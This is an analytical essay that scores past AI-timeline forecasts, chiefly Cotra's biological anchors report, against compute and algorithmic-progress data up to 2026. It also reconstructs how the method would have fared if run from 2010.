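In April 2015 Grace ran the calculation again, using an hourly budget instead of a price for the whole machine. Grace asked when an hour of brain-level computing would cost less than an hour of human work, taking $100 as the hourly wage of an expensive worker. Hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. Spreading that price over three years of continuous use gives the $3 an hour for Moravec's estimate, and Grace calculated that the hourly price had fallen below $100 in about 2009.

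For higher brain estimates, Grace assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. The table compares those forecasts with prices at the end of 2025, calculated by spreading Epoch AI's chip prices over three years in the same way. The last column extends Epoch AI's price trend.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Price per hour, 2015 | Forecast date for $100 an hour | Price per hour, end of 2025 | Date for $100 an hour on Epoch AI's trend |
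|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 2019 | $4 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking neurons) | $100,000 | 2027 | $430 | 2029 |
| 10²² (electrical activity) | $1 billion | 2043 | $4 million | 2052 |
| 10²⁵ (cell chemistry) | $1 trillion | 2055 | $4 billion | 2069 |

Prices fell about 230-fold between the two calculations, or tenfold every four and a half years. This fits Grace's trend well, though Epoch AI's chip prices make the fit look slightly better than it is.

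AI that meets the loose definition arrived between the date for Kurzweil's estimate and the date for spiking neurons. Grace hadn't picked either, and the article says only that the hardware would arrive somewhere in a "half-century long haze" that the world had already entered.

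## The 2020 biological anchors report, scored in 2026

Grace's dates covered half a century because the 2015 calculation gave no reason to prefer one brain estimate to another. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Draft report on AI timelines*, better known as the biological anchors report. She estimated when a project could afford to train a transformative model, one that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She gave each possible compute requirement a probability and combined them. She also used training anchors, so her requirements are totals in FLOP.

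### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's summary describes six anchors.

Cotra put the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain performs by age 32, at 10²⁸ FLOP. She set it well above a direct count partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones. A lower figure would also have implied that systems as large as AlphaStar, a video-game-playing program, had a substantial chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, the computation performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

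Three more anchors ask what it would take to train a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the network does per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of data points the network trains on, which rises with its number of parameters, or adjustable values. H is the horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the network better or worse. H might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to judge whether the sentence is true, but it would be months for a skill whose results take months to show. Cotra thought H was the largest uncertainty in the model, so she used a range from one second to a billion seconds and split it in three.

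The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years, but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Furthest it can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
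| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. (In her passage on algorithmic progress, Cotra gives medians for three of the anchors that differ from these by up to a factor of ten.)

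### From the requirement to a date

The last two columns of the table are Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. For hardware, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Together these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too low for late ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then. The model actually estimates when someone could afford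 the training, and Karnofsky treats its dates as bounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Cotra has since moved her own forecast much earlier. In 2022 her median for transformative AI became about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. In a later online discussion, she gave roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone.

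### Davidson's model and Crox's review

Tom Davidson built the best-known successor to Cotra's model. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) keeps her three inputs and adds a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some AI research speeds up further progress. His central estimate was that training a system able to do every task in the economy would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. A system able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives the model's median as 2043. The interactive version put full automation at about 2040.

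In February 2025 John Crox reran that interactive version with newer data from Epoch AI. A year later, Alexander used Crox's review to score Cotra's model. He found her spending and price forecasts roughly right and her forecast of algorithmic progress far too slow. The table compares her rates for the years after 2025 with the Epoch AI figures that Crox and Alexander used.

| Growth factor per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
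|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Spending on a training run | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | 10.7 to 12 |

Alexander's verdict on spending seems to rest on the fast growth that Cotra expected before 2025. The growth she expected after that was too slow to match the rate Crox used. Alexander also points out that both forecasters ignored the length of training runs, which had been increasing.

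Alexander's essay gives 3.6 both as the measured yearly growth in training compute and as the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. The measured figure fits the rest of his data, since 3.6 × 3.0 is close to his total of 10.7. The expected figure is harder to reconcile with other sources. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model, and Cotra's later rates multiply to about the same, although 3.6 could be right for what she expected before 2025. The gap between expected and actual growth was therefore probably wider than Alexander describes.

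### How the algorithmic forecast went wrong

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest one needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, which means the computing needed halved every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, a 2013 study by Grace. She did not examine it in detail, but a colleague thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

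She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because image classification had a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, whereas nobody could directly measure progress toward a transformative model. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction, since a threefold gain every year means a halving every seven and a half months. Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements are left to find.

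Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

### Why one rate outweighed six anchors

Alexander argues that the strange anchors, such as the one based on a billion years of worms, hardly affected the result because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. The three lowest anchors hold 30% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor holds the next 30%, so the median falls near the medium-horizon anchor. He says that deleting the other five anchors would barely change the forecast.

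A growth rate has a larger effect because it compounds. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon requirement was more than 11 orders of magnitude higher. The next table shows the year in which effective compute, starting from GPT-3, would reach each median at three constant growth rates. The middle column corrects only algorithmic progress.

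| Anchor | 2.6 times a year (Cotra's rates) | 5.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2032 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2035 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2053 | 2039 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2063 | 2044 | 2037 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress makes the medium-horizon date 12 years earlier. At Cotra's rates, the short-horizon and long-horizon dates are also 12 years apart, even though their requirements differ by a factor of 100,000. At the measured rates, that factor changes the date by only five years.

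This arithmetic ignores the ceilings in Cotra's model. She allowed the medium-horizon requirement to fall at most 1,000-fold, a limit it reaches in 2026 if algorithms improve threefold a year. After that, only training compute can grow, and even at 3.6 times a year the date moves from 2031 to 2035. A date near 2030 therefore requires raising the ceiling as well as correcting the rate.

Crox's review also supports Alexander's argument less than it first appears to. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's numbers. In the review, Epoch's growth rates alone move the model's date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox's second change was to estimate that AI in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and work forward from there, which cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moves the date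 further, to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028. Crox's overall figure of about 2030 is an average across scenarios, including some in which growth slows.

So in Davidson's model the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates. The model had no lower anchors to offset the requirement. Crox based his replacement for it on a judgement about existing AI that he admitted was hard to ground in evidence, whereas the revised growth rates corrected a factual error.

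### Single values where there should have been ranges

Cotra spread her estimate of the compute required over more than a dozen orders of magnitude but gave each anchor a single rate of algorithmic progress. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he objected that it treated price and efficiency trends as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

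Cotra's sources in 2020 were enough to show the problem. If we keep her price and spending trends and the medium-horizon anchor, a two-year halving time gives 2047 and the AlexNet study's 16 months gives 2043. A range that included halving times of seven or eight months would have reached 2035. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander had come to consider typical by 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030.

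*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran Cotra's model with estimates from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, which pushed the date later. The model gave a chance of about 35% by 2070, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given 50% by 2052. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 3.75%, so they evidently didn't believe even the lower figure.

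### New measurements in 2026

The measured growth factors mostly describe the years up to 2024, and evidence published since then makes the threefold figure for algorithms look less reliable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a halving every 13 months. That rate is closer to the AlexNet study's than to a threefold gain every year.

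Scale may explain the discrepancy. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In his made-up example, a technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Companies can measure their progress by how much computing last year's algorithms would have needed to match this year's model, and he guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this measure. Part of a gain measured this way comes from using more computing. A forecaster who multiplies the growth rates of computing and algorithmic efficiency will get past growth right, but should expect algorithmic progress to slow too if training runs stop getting bigger.

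In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, helped to analyse it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that across 13 models the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing, would suggest that the fall should slow down.

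The flat part of the record is as hard to score as the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Growth of 10.7 times a year would have multiplied effective compute several hundredfold in that time. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Cotra's model had no separate input for either.

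In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the steep section is partly OpenAI catching up, since the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. Mowshowitz also mentions a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it, and says OpenAI admits that the sample of test text is small.

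Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broader indices of capability show no break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and these indices is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

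Cotra's rate was still too slow, since even Patel and Han's small models improved about twice as fast as she assumed. But the measured total of 10.7 to 12 is a rough average, and progress at individual companies included long pauses and sudden jumps.

### The anchors remain untested

Alexander thinks the anchors held up well because they match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go. This is an impression. Testing an anchor would take a training run as large as the anchor requires. If effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate, it will be about 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2026, measured by how much compute 2020 algorithms would need to match it. So far it has passed only the lifetime anchor's median, in about 2025.

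AI that meets the loose definition of human-level arrived as effective compute rose from about 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, a range that includes the lifetime anchor. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight. The anchor would be a striking success if she had been forecasting that kind of AI, but she was forecasting AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, and AI has not yet had that effect.

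Alexander also rules out the shortest horizons, since AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and still isn't AGI. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can complete with H, the amount of data needed to judge a small change during training. The short-horizon anchor predicts transformative AI at around 10³² FLOP, which is still about a hundred times more than anyone has used. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that nobody can use H in practice to estimate training requirements. H is hard to measure, and techniques such as teaching easy tasks before hard ones can reduce the computing needed.

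If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, the short-horizon anchor comes within reach in 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2031. Slower growth in spending could delay this. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute is growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because budgets are rising, and that cheaper hardware alone would increase it only 1.4-fold a year. Maintaining the current pace would require training systems costing $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing at the end of 2028 but algorithms still improved threefold a year, the medium-horizon anchor would come within reach in about 2033.

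## Taking the training-cost calculation back before deep learning

We have only six years of evidence against which to check the biological anchors report. Running its calculation from 2010 gives a longer test. It is also a harder one, because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach to AI only after AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

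The 2010 run has to be a reconstruction, since hardly anyone at the time thought training would take most of the computing in AI. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes how earlier AI research differed from today's. In Moravec's day, a chess program was a search procedure that someone wrote and then ran, perhaps after some trial games to adjust the value of a bishop. Even researchers who wanted machines to learn from large amounts of data had no good way to use much computing power for it. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings, and the winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Today a team would train one larger model. Back then, wider networks helped little, and networks with more than a few layers didn't work because the signal that corrects the early layers faded or grew too large as it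 passed back through the network.

### What a forecaster could have used in 2010

The lifetime anchor requires only an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is multiplied by a billion seconds. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second gives 10²³ operations, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ gives 2 × 10²⁵. An estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from the same 10²⁴ but raises it by a factor of about 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more data than people do. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Nobody could have known this in 2010, so a strict backtest has to use the lower totals.

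A forecaster could have estimated the compute needed to train a brain-sized network from an old rule of thumb that a network needs about ten training examples for each adjustable connection. A network with 10¹⁵ connections would then need 10¹⁶ examples. If it spends one second on each and runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's medians for brain-sized networks run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, so this crude estimate is at the bottom of her range.

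The harder choice is which computing to extrapolate. One option is the largest neural-network training runs of the time, which took several days on a graphics card. A card that sustains 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for five days performs about 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet used around five times as much two years later. In Epoch AI's historical data, the computing used in training runs doubled about every 20 months until 2010, or grew tenfold every five and a half years. Epoch AI compiled the data much later, but a diligent forecaster could have estimated roughly the same trend from published papers.

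The other option is to start from the world's largest computer. Tianhe-1A could have performed 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, about 200,000 times as much as the largest AI training run. In Sandberg and Bostrom's trend, supercomputer speed grows tenfold every 3.7 years.

The table shows when each starting point reaches each requirement, assuming no algorithmic progress. The last row uses a 2020 estimate for comparison.

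| Requirement | Training FLOP | Forecast from the largest AI run | Forecast from the fastest supercomputer | When an AI run reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, Moravec's brain estimate | 10²³ | 2043 | 2013 | 2019 |
| Lifetime, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 2049 | 2017 | about 2022 |
| Lifetime, Kurzweil's brain estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2056 | 2022 | about 2023 |
| Brain-sized network, ten examples per connection | 10³¹ | 2088 | 2043 | not yet |
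| Cotra's medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2107 | 2056 | not yet |

Extrapolating AI training runs with the lifetime anchor would have put human-level AI in the 2040s or 2050s, much later than 2023 to 2026, when AI that meets the loose definition arrived. Extrapolating supercomputers with the same anchor would have given a date between one and 13 years too early. The supercomputer forecast also predicted hardware well. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the fastest supercomputer reached that speed in 2018, a year after the forecast date.

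So moving from run-time anchors to training anchors can turn an early forecast into a late one, depending on whether the forecaster thinks AI researchers will keep spending what they spend now.

### The speed-up around 2010

AI researchers' spending changed almost immediately. According to Epoch AI, the doubling time for the computing used in training runs fell from about 20 months to about six. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts this as one of only two kinks in the history of AI. The other came around 2024, when models began to use much more computing to answer each question. Alexander points out that the 2010 kink came before Cotra's forecast, so she had already taken it into account. A forecaster in 2010 could not yet have seen it in the data.

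Between 2010 and 2020, the largest training runs grew about a millionfold. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of price decline, cheaper computing would account for a factor of about 60. The remaining factor of roughly 17,000 would have to come from using more hardware for longer. AI companies in the 2010s increased both their computing power and their spending on it, whereas Moravec's colleagues had worked for 30 years on machines that got cheaper without getting faster.

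The 200,000-fold gap between AI runs and the largest supercomputer was visible in 2010, so there was clearly room to grow. But there was reason to pay for larger runs only if a method kept improving with more computing. To predict the date of the speed-up, forecasters would have had to predict when researchers would find such a method, which they couldn't do from hardware prices.

One of Cotra's arguments would have shifted the forecast in the wrong direction here. She reasoned that if a training run of AlphaStar's size, or even a few orders of magnitude larger, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed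 the other anchors.

Applied in 2010, the same rule would have excluded requirements below 10¹⁷ FLOP and counted against anything up to 10²¹. That would have been correct, since runs of that size couldn't produce transformative AI. But the rule depends on companies knowing what a larger run would achieve. In 2010 they didn't, and within two years a run only about five times larger than the biggest of 2010 had changed the direction of the field.

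### Would earlier years also have pointed to 2050?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary Open Philanthropy defends its forecast by saying it tried to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, "would also have pointed to around 2050". A stable date would count in the method's favour, because forecasts that follow Platt's law move a year later every year.

But Yudkowsky wrote that line himself. When his own character later asks how the model fits the past, Yudkowsky leaves the answer blank and notes that he can't predict it. Karnofsky, replying for the real Open Philanthropy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, objected that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report doesn't make.

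Cotra charted how much computing various sums of money would have bought at earlier dates, and used the chart to rule out requirements that someone could already have afforded. This is a sensible check, but it isn't a backtest, which would rerun the whole model from an earlier date and report the new median.

The 2010 calculation can easily give a date near 2050, as two sets of assumptions with almost nothing in common show. The medium-horizon anchor gives 2045 if the calculation starts from Tianhe-1A and better algorithms reduce the requirement 1,000-fold, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor. The plain lifetime anchor gives 2049 if the calculation starts from the largest AI run and ignores algorithmic progress. Starting from the largest AI run instead of Tianhe-1A moves the medium-horizon date to about 2090, with the same 1,000-fold reduction.

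Yudkowsky guessed that someone looking back could always find one trend, out of a thousand possible ones, that AI had followed, but that nobody at the time would have known which to pick. This objection applies to any reconstruction made in 2026, including the table above, but the table still shows how far apart the reasonable choices were.

### Yudkowsky's two tests

Yudkowsky proposed a backtest of his own, aimed at algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a task halves every T years, then methods that are t years old should be able to do the task with

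extra computing = 2^(t/T)

times as much as current methods use. Cotra's halving times were mostly two to three years. Yudkowsky worked out what that would mean for two famous systems.

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 that can relate any word in a passage directly to any earlier one. Two years is about one halving, so researchers using only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computing. His other example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Ten years is three or four halvings, so a program using 2006 methods should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing.

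Yudkowsky found both conclusions absurd. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had only just published a way to train somewhat deeper networks, by training the layers one at a time before joining them, and even this stopped working at around a dozen layers. Cotra's rate implies that methods became about 50 times more efficient over the 15 years to 2021, so researchers should be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with pre-deep-learning methods and 50 times the computing.

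At the faster rate that Alexander used to correct Cotra's model, a threefold gain each year, matching GPT-2 would take nine times as much computing and matching AlphaGo about 59,000 times as much. These figures are easier to believe, but they are right only if some finite amount of extra computing would be enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the comments that Cotra would call her halving time an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. That seems right, and Yudkowsky chose two of the field's most celebrated successes, where algorithms had probably improved more than usual. But transformative AI would be a bigger success than either, so an average is an awkward basis for forecasting it.

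In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's report also distinguishes steady improvements from breakthroughs that make a practically impossible task "broadly feasible". The tests don't account for this distinction. Her halving times come from studies of steady improvement, but a test that goes back to 2006 covers a period with at least one breakthrough, and probably several.

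### What a funded team could have done

Replying in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cotra defined the computing required in a given year by imagining a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, who set out that year to solve the task. They have two to five years and a budget that may exceed all the money in the world. They can buy as much computing, data and low-skilled labour as they like at that year's prices. The difficulty of the task is the cost of the cheapest plan that would work, and the computing requirement is the amount of computing the team would buy. Cotra distinguished this from the amount needed with that year's published methods.

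This changes both tests, because the team can invent new methods. A team that began work on a GPT-2-level system in 2015 would have had until 2020, and might itself have invented the transformer. Cotra thought such a team could have matched GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more computing, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

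The definition suits a forecast, since a project with that much money wouldn't limit itself to published techniques. But it is nearly impossible to test, because nobody can give a team from 2006 a trillion dollars and see what it builds by 2011. Training an old network with more compute tests only Yudkowsky's reading of the model, because Cotra's also depends on what good researchers would have thought of under different circumstances. She called her definition convoluted and said it was the best she had managed in about ten hours of thinking.

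In the 2010 run, the team would have finished by 2015 at the latest. It could well have discovered that deep networks on graphics cards work, as AlexNet showed in 2012. Discovering the transformer by 2015 would have been much harder, though an unlimited budget for experiments might have helped. So even with Cotra's definition, any estimate of the 2010 requirement depends on an assumption about how quickly spending could have produced new ideas.

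### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess offers cleaner evidence because old programs still run and anyone can measure how well they play. Christiano commissioned experiments from a researcher named Hippke and described the results in a comment that *Biological Anchors* quotes at length. He compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He chose that version because later ones judge positions with a trained neural network, and he wanted to focus on the computing a program uses during a game rather than during its development.

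Christiano calculated that a team with modern software could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, and that a team with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By this measure hardware had improved much more than software, even though investment in chess software had grown faster.

Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, so a factor of 50 over 21 years means a halving every 3.7 years. That is slower than the rate Cotra assumed for any of her anchors. Taken alone, this would suggest that she was too optimistic about algorithmic progress.

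With the same programs and computers, the answer reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Christiano found that software looks far more important than hardware with that target, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, saw why in Hippke's graphs. When a fixed chess program gets exponentially more computing, its Elo, the rating that measures playing strength, grows only logarithmically, so each further doubling of the computing adds less. Steiner sketched the history with a toy formula:

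Elo = log(log(computing)) + time

The first term is the gain from hardware and the second is the gain from better software. If computing grows exponentially, log(computing) is proportional to time, and with suitable units

Elo = log(t) + t

so that the rate of improvement is 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, is larger at first and then shrinks, while software keeps contributing 1. Before t = 1, hardware drives most of the progress, and afterwards software does. Steiner got the formula by looking at the graph and ignored all the constants, so it can't tell us when the change happened in chess. It does show how two people could measure the same field at different times and disagree completely about what drives it.

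Christiano thought the right measure depends on the question. The factor of 50 is useful for estimating how much of an advantage 20 years of software progress would give one project over its rivals. A forecaster who uses a training anchor is instead asking how much computing today's methods would need to do something no machine has done. That is much more like asking how much computing Fritz would need to play at the 2015 level.

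### Old networks against new ones

Language models allow a more direct version of Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test. Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Mark Xu, a commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, pointed to graphs comparing the two in a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage about as well as transformers, but further into the passage they stopped improving, while transformers kept improving because they made better use of the earlier words.

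In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving about every nine months. They then trained small models with and without the main improvements from those years. The improvements they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that others described in the literature would add less than another factor of 10. Together, these would leave a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

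They found much of it by training LSTMs and transformers at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating this to the largest models, they accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. In small models, algorithms had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. Patel and Han's slower rate for small models in 2026 fits this pattern.

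Suppose that the error of each network falls as a power of the computing C used to train it, in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. To match a new network trained with C, the old design needs extra computing in proportion to

C^(b/a − 1)

which keeps growing as C grows. To take made-up numbers, let b be 20% larger than a and let the two designs perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, the old design needs 16 times as much computing as the new one. At 10²⁵ it needs 100 times as much. If the old design also has a floor below which its error never falls, then past a certain point no amount of computing is enough.

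This makes Yudkowsky's "around 2x" for GPT-2 look too low, although his broader suspicion that old methods can't catch up is harder to settle. If only the slopes differ, old methods can still catch up, but doing so takes more and more compute. The 2020 comparison suggests that LSTMs might also stop improving at some point, at least on long passages. For Go, the gap between 2006 and 2016 reflects several changes of method, and there is no reason to expect a single number to cover all of them.

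### Why no fixed exchange rate exists

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether anyone seriously believed that old methods could match new ones with a reasonable amount of extra computing. She asked, for example, whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions, could compete with GPT-3 however much it was scaled up.

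Mark Xu's answer, quoted in *Biological Anchors*, was that every algorithm improves with more computing over some range, above which returns diminish steeply. Within the small range of an old algorithm, old and new methods perform similarly, perhaps within a factor of ten, though he admitted that this figure was a guess. New algorithms are better partly because they use computing more efficiently, but also because their range is much larger.

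Xu used this to defend forecasts based on computing. He argued that new algorithms mostly let progress keep pace with hardware, so much of what they achieve is due to hardware. This fits the history since 2010 fairly well. Researchers had little use for a thousand graphics cards until they had networks that could benefit from that much computing. Training runs then grew a millionfold in ten years.

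But Xu's account creates a problem for Cotra's anchors, which all start from how much computing the algorithms of 2020 would need. Kosoy pointed out that this figure may be meaningless if those algorithms stop improving long before they reach that much computing. Xu proposed converting future computing into its 2020 equivalent at a rate that rises smoothly over time. Kosoy asked why the relation between computing and performance should stay the same across very different algorithms, and Xu replied without giving a reason. Kokotajlo was less worried because he thought about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. He said Cotra gave that a 50% chance.

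Measurements of effective compute have the same weakness. Nobody has trained a 2020-style network large enough to match a model of 2026, so researchers can only estimate how much computing that would take by extending a curve. The estimate is a useful summary of how fast AI has improved, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an amount of computing that someone could have bought in 2020.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that scaling laws for transformers have mostly continued to work, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. Training runs have grown several thousandfold since GPT-3, although developers also changed their methods. But Cotra's medium-horizon anchor assumes that the methods of 2020 would keep improving with more than a hundred billion times GPT-3's computing.

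## How the dates compare with each other and with rival forecasts

The table below compares the main runs. Its last column shows which input contributed most to the gap between the forecast hardware date and the real one. The two 2010 rows are reconstructions. The 2020 row uses only Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which is closest to her median. The second-to-last column is still a projection for Cotra and Kurzweil because the hardware hasn't arrived.

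| Run | Requirement | Budget rule | Forecast hardware date | Actual hardware date | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, Moravec | 10¹² operations/s | $1 million | 1987 | 2000 | starting price too low |
| 1978, Moravec | 10¹² operations/s | $10 million | 1998 | 1998–1999 | little error |
| 1988, Moravec | 10¹³ operations/s | $10 million | before 2010 | 2003 | prices fell faster |
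| 1988, Moravec | 10¹³ operations/s | $1,000 | by 2030 | 2017 | prices fell faster |
| 1997, Moravec | 10¹⁴ operations/s | largest supercomputer | 2008 | 2005 | budgets grew |
| 1997, Moravec | 10¹⁴ operations/s | $1,000 | 2020s | 2020–2026 | little error |
| 1999, Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations/s | $1,000 | 2020 | about 2039 | prices fell more slowly |
| 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $100 million | 2019 | 2022, for $600 million | prices fell more slowly |
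| 2009, Moravec | 10¹⁴ operations/s | a home computer | 2029–2039 | 2020 | graphics cards left out |
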